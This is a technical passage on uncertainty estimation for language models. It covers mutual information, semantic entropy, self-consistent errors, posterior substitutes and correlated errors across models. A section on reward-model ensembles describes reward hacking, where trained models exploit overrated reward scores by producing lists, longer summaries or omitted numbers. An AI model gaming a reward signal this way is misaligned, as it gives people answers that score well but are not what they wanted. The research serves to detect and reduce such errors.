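Malinin and Gales compared the members of an ensemble at two levels. At the token level, the calculation is the same as for any classifier, with the vocabulary as the possible outcomes and the sentence so far as part of the input. At the sequence level, the outcomes are whole sentences, so the measures have to be estimated by averaging over a sample of sentences. One kind of estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the sampled sentences. The other adds up the token-level uncertainty at each position, so it also accounts for tokens the models might have written instead. Both divide by the length of the sentence, because total surprise grows with length.

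Adding up token-level disagreement can count the same disagreement twice. Suppose two equally weighted models predict two tokens, and model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 both times while model B gives it 0.1. The first token has a mutual information of 0.368 nats. Seeing that token changes the weights to 0.9 for the model that favored it and 0.1 for the other, so the second token adds only 0.146 nats, for a total of 0.514. If we keep the weights equal throughout, as the usual token-level estimate does, the total is 0.736 nats, which is more than the 0.693 nats of uncertainty about which model is right. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that their token-level estimate of mutual information does not approach the exact value, however many sentences they sample. It is still convenient because it needs only the sentences that the ensemble already produces.

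In tests on ensembles of ten translation models and ensembles of six speech recognition models, total uncertainty was best at finding bad output. Ranking English-to-German translations by total uncertainty got 46% of the way from a random order to a perfect one, compared with 29% for the best epistemic measure.

Epistemic measures were much better at detecting unfamiliar input to the translation models. When the English-to-German ensemble received French sentences, it often copied the French words into its output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for French than for English, and its AUROC was at most 0.271. Mutual information and reverse mutual information, which measure disagreement between the models, reached 0.652 and 0.796 despite this confidence.

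### Semantic entropy

Models can also disagree about wording alone. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which differ as text but are the same answer. If one model writes "10 cents" with probability 0.9 and another writes "$0.10" with probability 0.9, the mutual information is 0.368 nats, even though both models give the same price.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The method measures uncertainty over the meanings of answers rather than their wording. It randomly samples several answers to the same question from a language model, then groups answers that imply each other, treating them as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over these groups.

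Suppose four of ten answers are "10 cents", three are "$0.10" and three are "ten cents". The entropy over wordings is 1.089 nats, but the semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers mean the same thing. If the ten answers instead named three different prices in the same proportions, the semantic entropy would also be 1.089 nats. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence measures, in both question answering and longer texts.

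However, all the answers come from one model with one set of parameters, so semantic entropy estimates the entropy of that model's own prediction. The decomposition for a given model counts this entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Semantic entropy leaves out the epistemic term, which is the divergence from other plausible models.

The entropy of one model's sampled answers can detect ignorance, because training often makes a model vary its answers when it doesn't know the right one. A model that has seen nothing about a person's birthday gets the lowest expected log loss by spreading its probability over many dates. The method fails when the model has learned a single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.999 as the capital of Australia. Fifteen sampled answers will then all be "Sydney" 98.5% of the time, and the entropy is 0.008 nats. If an equally plausible model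 gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.999, the mutual information is 0.685 nats, but sampling more answers from the first model cannot reveal this disagreement.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if fifteen sampled answers all had the same meaning as the answer the model gives without randomness. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common in larger models, while other errors were much rarer.

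The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered science questions. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input and is trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Model's own estimate that the answer is true | 0.625 | 0.763 |
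| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| Probes on the same model and a second one | 0.866 | 0.941 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation, and correct answers can't vary less than these errors do. More informatively, every other score also did worse on them, including the probes, which do not depend on sampling.

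### Substitutes for the posterior

The simplest way to get several models to compare is to alter the one we have. *TokUR* (2025) adds random low-rank noise to a model's weights, so a small set of random numbers determines the change to a large table of weights. The altered copies process the same text, and the differences between their token probabilities give an estimate of epistemic uncertainty for each token. As in Lee and Har's robot experiments, a set of models close to a single trained one substitutes for the posterior.

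Running several copies of a large model takes a lot of computation, so Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, replaced the copies with small models like those that draft text in speculative decoding. They treated three noisy copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the true posterior. They then trained six smaller models on different subsets of the large model's answers to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

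Their estimate is the average KL divergence from the small models to the average of the noisy copies. It has two parts, by the same algebra that relates mutual information to the expected pairwise KL divergence:

average of KL(q_k ‖ p̄) = disagreement among the small models + KL(q̄ ‖ p̄)

Here q_k is the prediction of one small model, q̄ is the average of the small models' predictions, and p̄ is the average of the noisy copies' predictions. In practice, another trained model approximates p̄.

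The table shows how much the estimates differed from the disagreement among the noisy copies, and how well the resulting scores identified wrong answers to GSM8K problems. "Untrained" means the small models had no extra training on the large model's answers.

| Models compared | Error in the estimate | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of the large model (*TokUR*) | – | 0.782 |
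| Untrained, 3 billion parameters | 0.327 | 0.785 |
| Trained, 3 billion parameters | 0.204 | 0.784 |
| Trained, 1 billion parameters | 0.444 | 0.778 |

Training reduced the error in the estimate by 38% but did not improve the detection of wrong answers. The smallest models had by far the largest error in the estimate, yet detected wrong answers almost as well as the larger models. Perhaps the noisy copies are a poor substitute for the posterior, or perhaps all the scores mainly reflect how hard a problem is. The main benefit is the saving in computation, but only with the smallest models, which needed 58% as much computation as *TokUR*. The models with 3 billion parameters needed 108%.

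Mixture-of-experts language models already contain parts that one could compare. Each layer has many small networks called experts, and for every token it selects a few of them and adds up their weighted outputs. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, measured how similar the selected experts' outputs were, treating dissimilarity as disagreement. Averaged over five sets of questions, this score detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.717 for Gemma 4 but only 0.397 for OLMoE, which is worse than guessing. Experts are a doubtful substitute for the posterior because the model learns to use the sum of their outputs, so two experts can contribute differently to the same answer without representing competing answers.

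Fonseca and colleagues got much better results from a classifier trained on many internal signals at once. Its AUROC was 0.912 for Gemma and 0.882 for OLMoE, compared with 0.584 and 0.770 for a semantic uncertainty score based on five sampled answers. The classifier learns to recognise mistakes from examples labelled by another language model, so it does not estimate the integral. Fonseca and colleagues also warn that a model may be certain about falsehoods it learned from its training data, and that detectors based on sampling or internal signals will tend to miss them.

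A score can use KL divergence without comparing models. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) uses it to measure how far a model's attention, the weight it puts on each earlier token, is from an even spread. A classifier based on these divergences had an AUROC of 0.78 on multi-step reasoning questions, against 0.70 for semantic entropy. Because the divergences are computed from a single model, they don't measure whether another plausible model would answer differently.

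A separately trained language model is a more natural source of disagreement. The available models then serve as the posterior, usually with equal weight, although they differ in size and training data. Tan and colleagues found that comparing two such models can reveal many self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

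They trained a probe on the second model's internal states as it read the first model's answer. For the self-consistent errors of a smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion parameters, a probe on the same model had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on the large Llama model raised this to 0.879, but the Llama probe alone reached 0.874, so most of the improvement came from the Llama probe being better. Still, adding a probe on a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC to 0.845, even though that probe alone reached only 0.813, so a different model can help even when its own probe is worse.

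### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, and then train a language model to write answers that score highly. Training the language model causes covariate shift, because its answers become less like those in the comparisons.

This shift is more dangerous than an accidental one because it favours answers that the reward model overrates. If a system writes 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it may keep an excellent answer or one whose score is much too high. Training the system to maximise the score has the same effect, known as reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models could help if its members disagree about the answers that one of them overrates.

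Comparing raw scores can be misleading, though. A reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer from the difference between their scores:

p(people prefer answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂))

Adding 10 to a reward model's score for every answer to a question doesn't change the preferences it predicts. Two reward models can therefore give very different scores even though the KL divergence between their predicted preferences is zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair of answers close to zero.

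One study trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each version into five reward models for each task. On comparisons like those in their training data, the 25 models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But two models with different initial training chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Disagreement grew further when the researchers trained a language model to score highly on one of the reward models.

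Combining reward models improved the results. When a single reward model of the largest size tested chose the best of several summaries of online posts, an even larger reward model, used as a judge, scored the chosen summary higher than the original language model's in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% for the average of five reward models that shared their initial training, and to 90% for five that did not. The judge had learned from the same comparisons as the smaller reward models and might share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a language model that had not seen those comparisons as a judge. Ensembles still did better under this second judge, but its ratings also showed more reward hacking.

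Eisenstein and colleagues tried penalising answers that the ensemble members disagreed about, by subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average. This usually did about as well as the plain average, and slightly better with smaller models on the summaries.

The ensemble's members also shared some errors. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% with the ensemble, although only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every member rewarded these changes, so penalising disagreement could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers so far from familiar ones that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

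A simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose that each reward model's error has variance 1, half of it from an error that all the models share and half from independent errors. The average of K models then has an error variance of

0.5 + 0.5/K

With five models this is 0.6, and it never falls below 0.5. The spread of the members' scores reflects only the independent half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes this argument more formally, proving that ensembles reduce reward hacking when their members are unbiased and deriving how quickly the benefit grows with the number of members. But it notes that developers often train all the members from the same base model, which can give them the same flawed preferences that averaging does not remove.

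### Agreement as evidence

When two language models agree that a claim is true, the value of the second opinion depends on how often each model is wrong and on how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both models accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, 9.8% when ρ is 0.36, and 20% when ρ is 1.

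Suppose each model also accepts 90% of true claims, their errors on true claims have the same correlation, and half of all claims are true. A claim that one model accepts then has an 82% probability of being true. If a second model accepts it too, the probability rises to 95% with independent errors and to 90% with a correlation of 0.36. With a correlation of 1, the probability stays at 82%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters on five datasets, using both the models' yes-or-no answers and probes trained to recognise true claims. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models' answers both accepted were false. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, the share was below 3%. Disagreement between two probes revealed only about two fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

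Other comparisons also found many shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models made independent errors and were each right only 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

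The 87% covers only models that were already wrong and had few wrong options to choose from, so it is consistent with Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6%. Their test used questions with no fixed options, and the second model was larger and could also answer correctly.

More capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that shared error fell faster than disagreement as their models grew, which suggests the opposite, but they measured log loss rather than wrong answers.

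The common precaution of choosing a checker from a different model family made little difference in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. With one type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy mattered more. On average, both probes accepted 9.1% of false claims, while both models accepted 13.3% in their own answers, even though the probes' errors were at least as correlated. A low error rate is therefore the first thing to look for in a second model.

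Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with one that contradicts it, such as the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted on the three harder datasets. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. If both do so, their answers look exactly like those of two models that are right, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers cannot distinguish the two cases without further assumptions.
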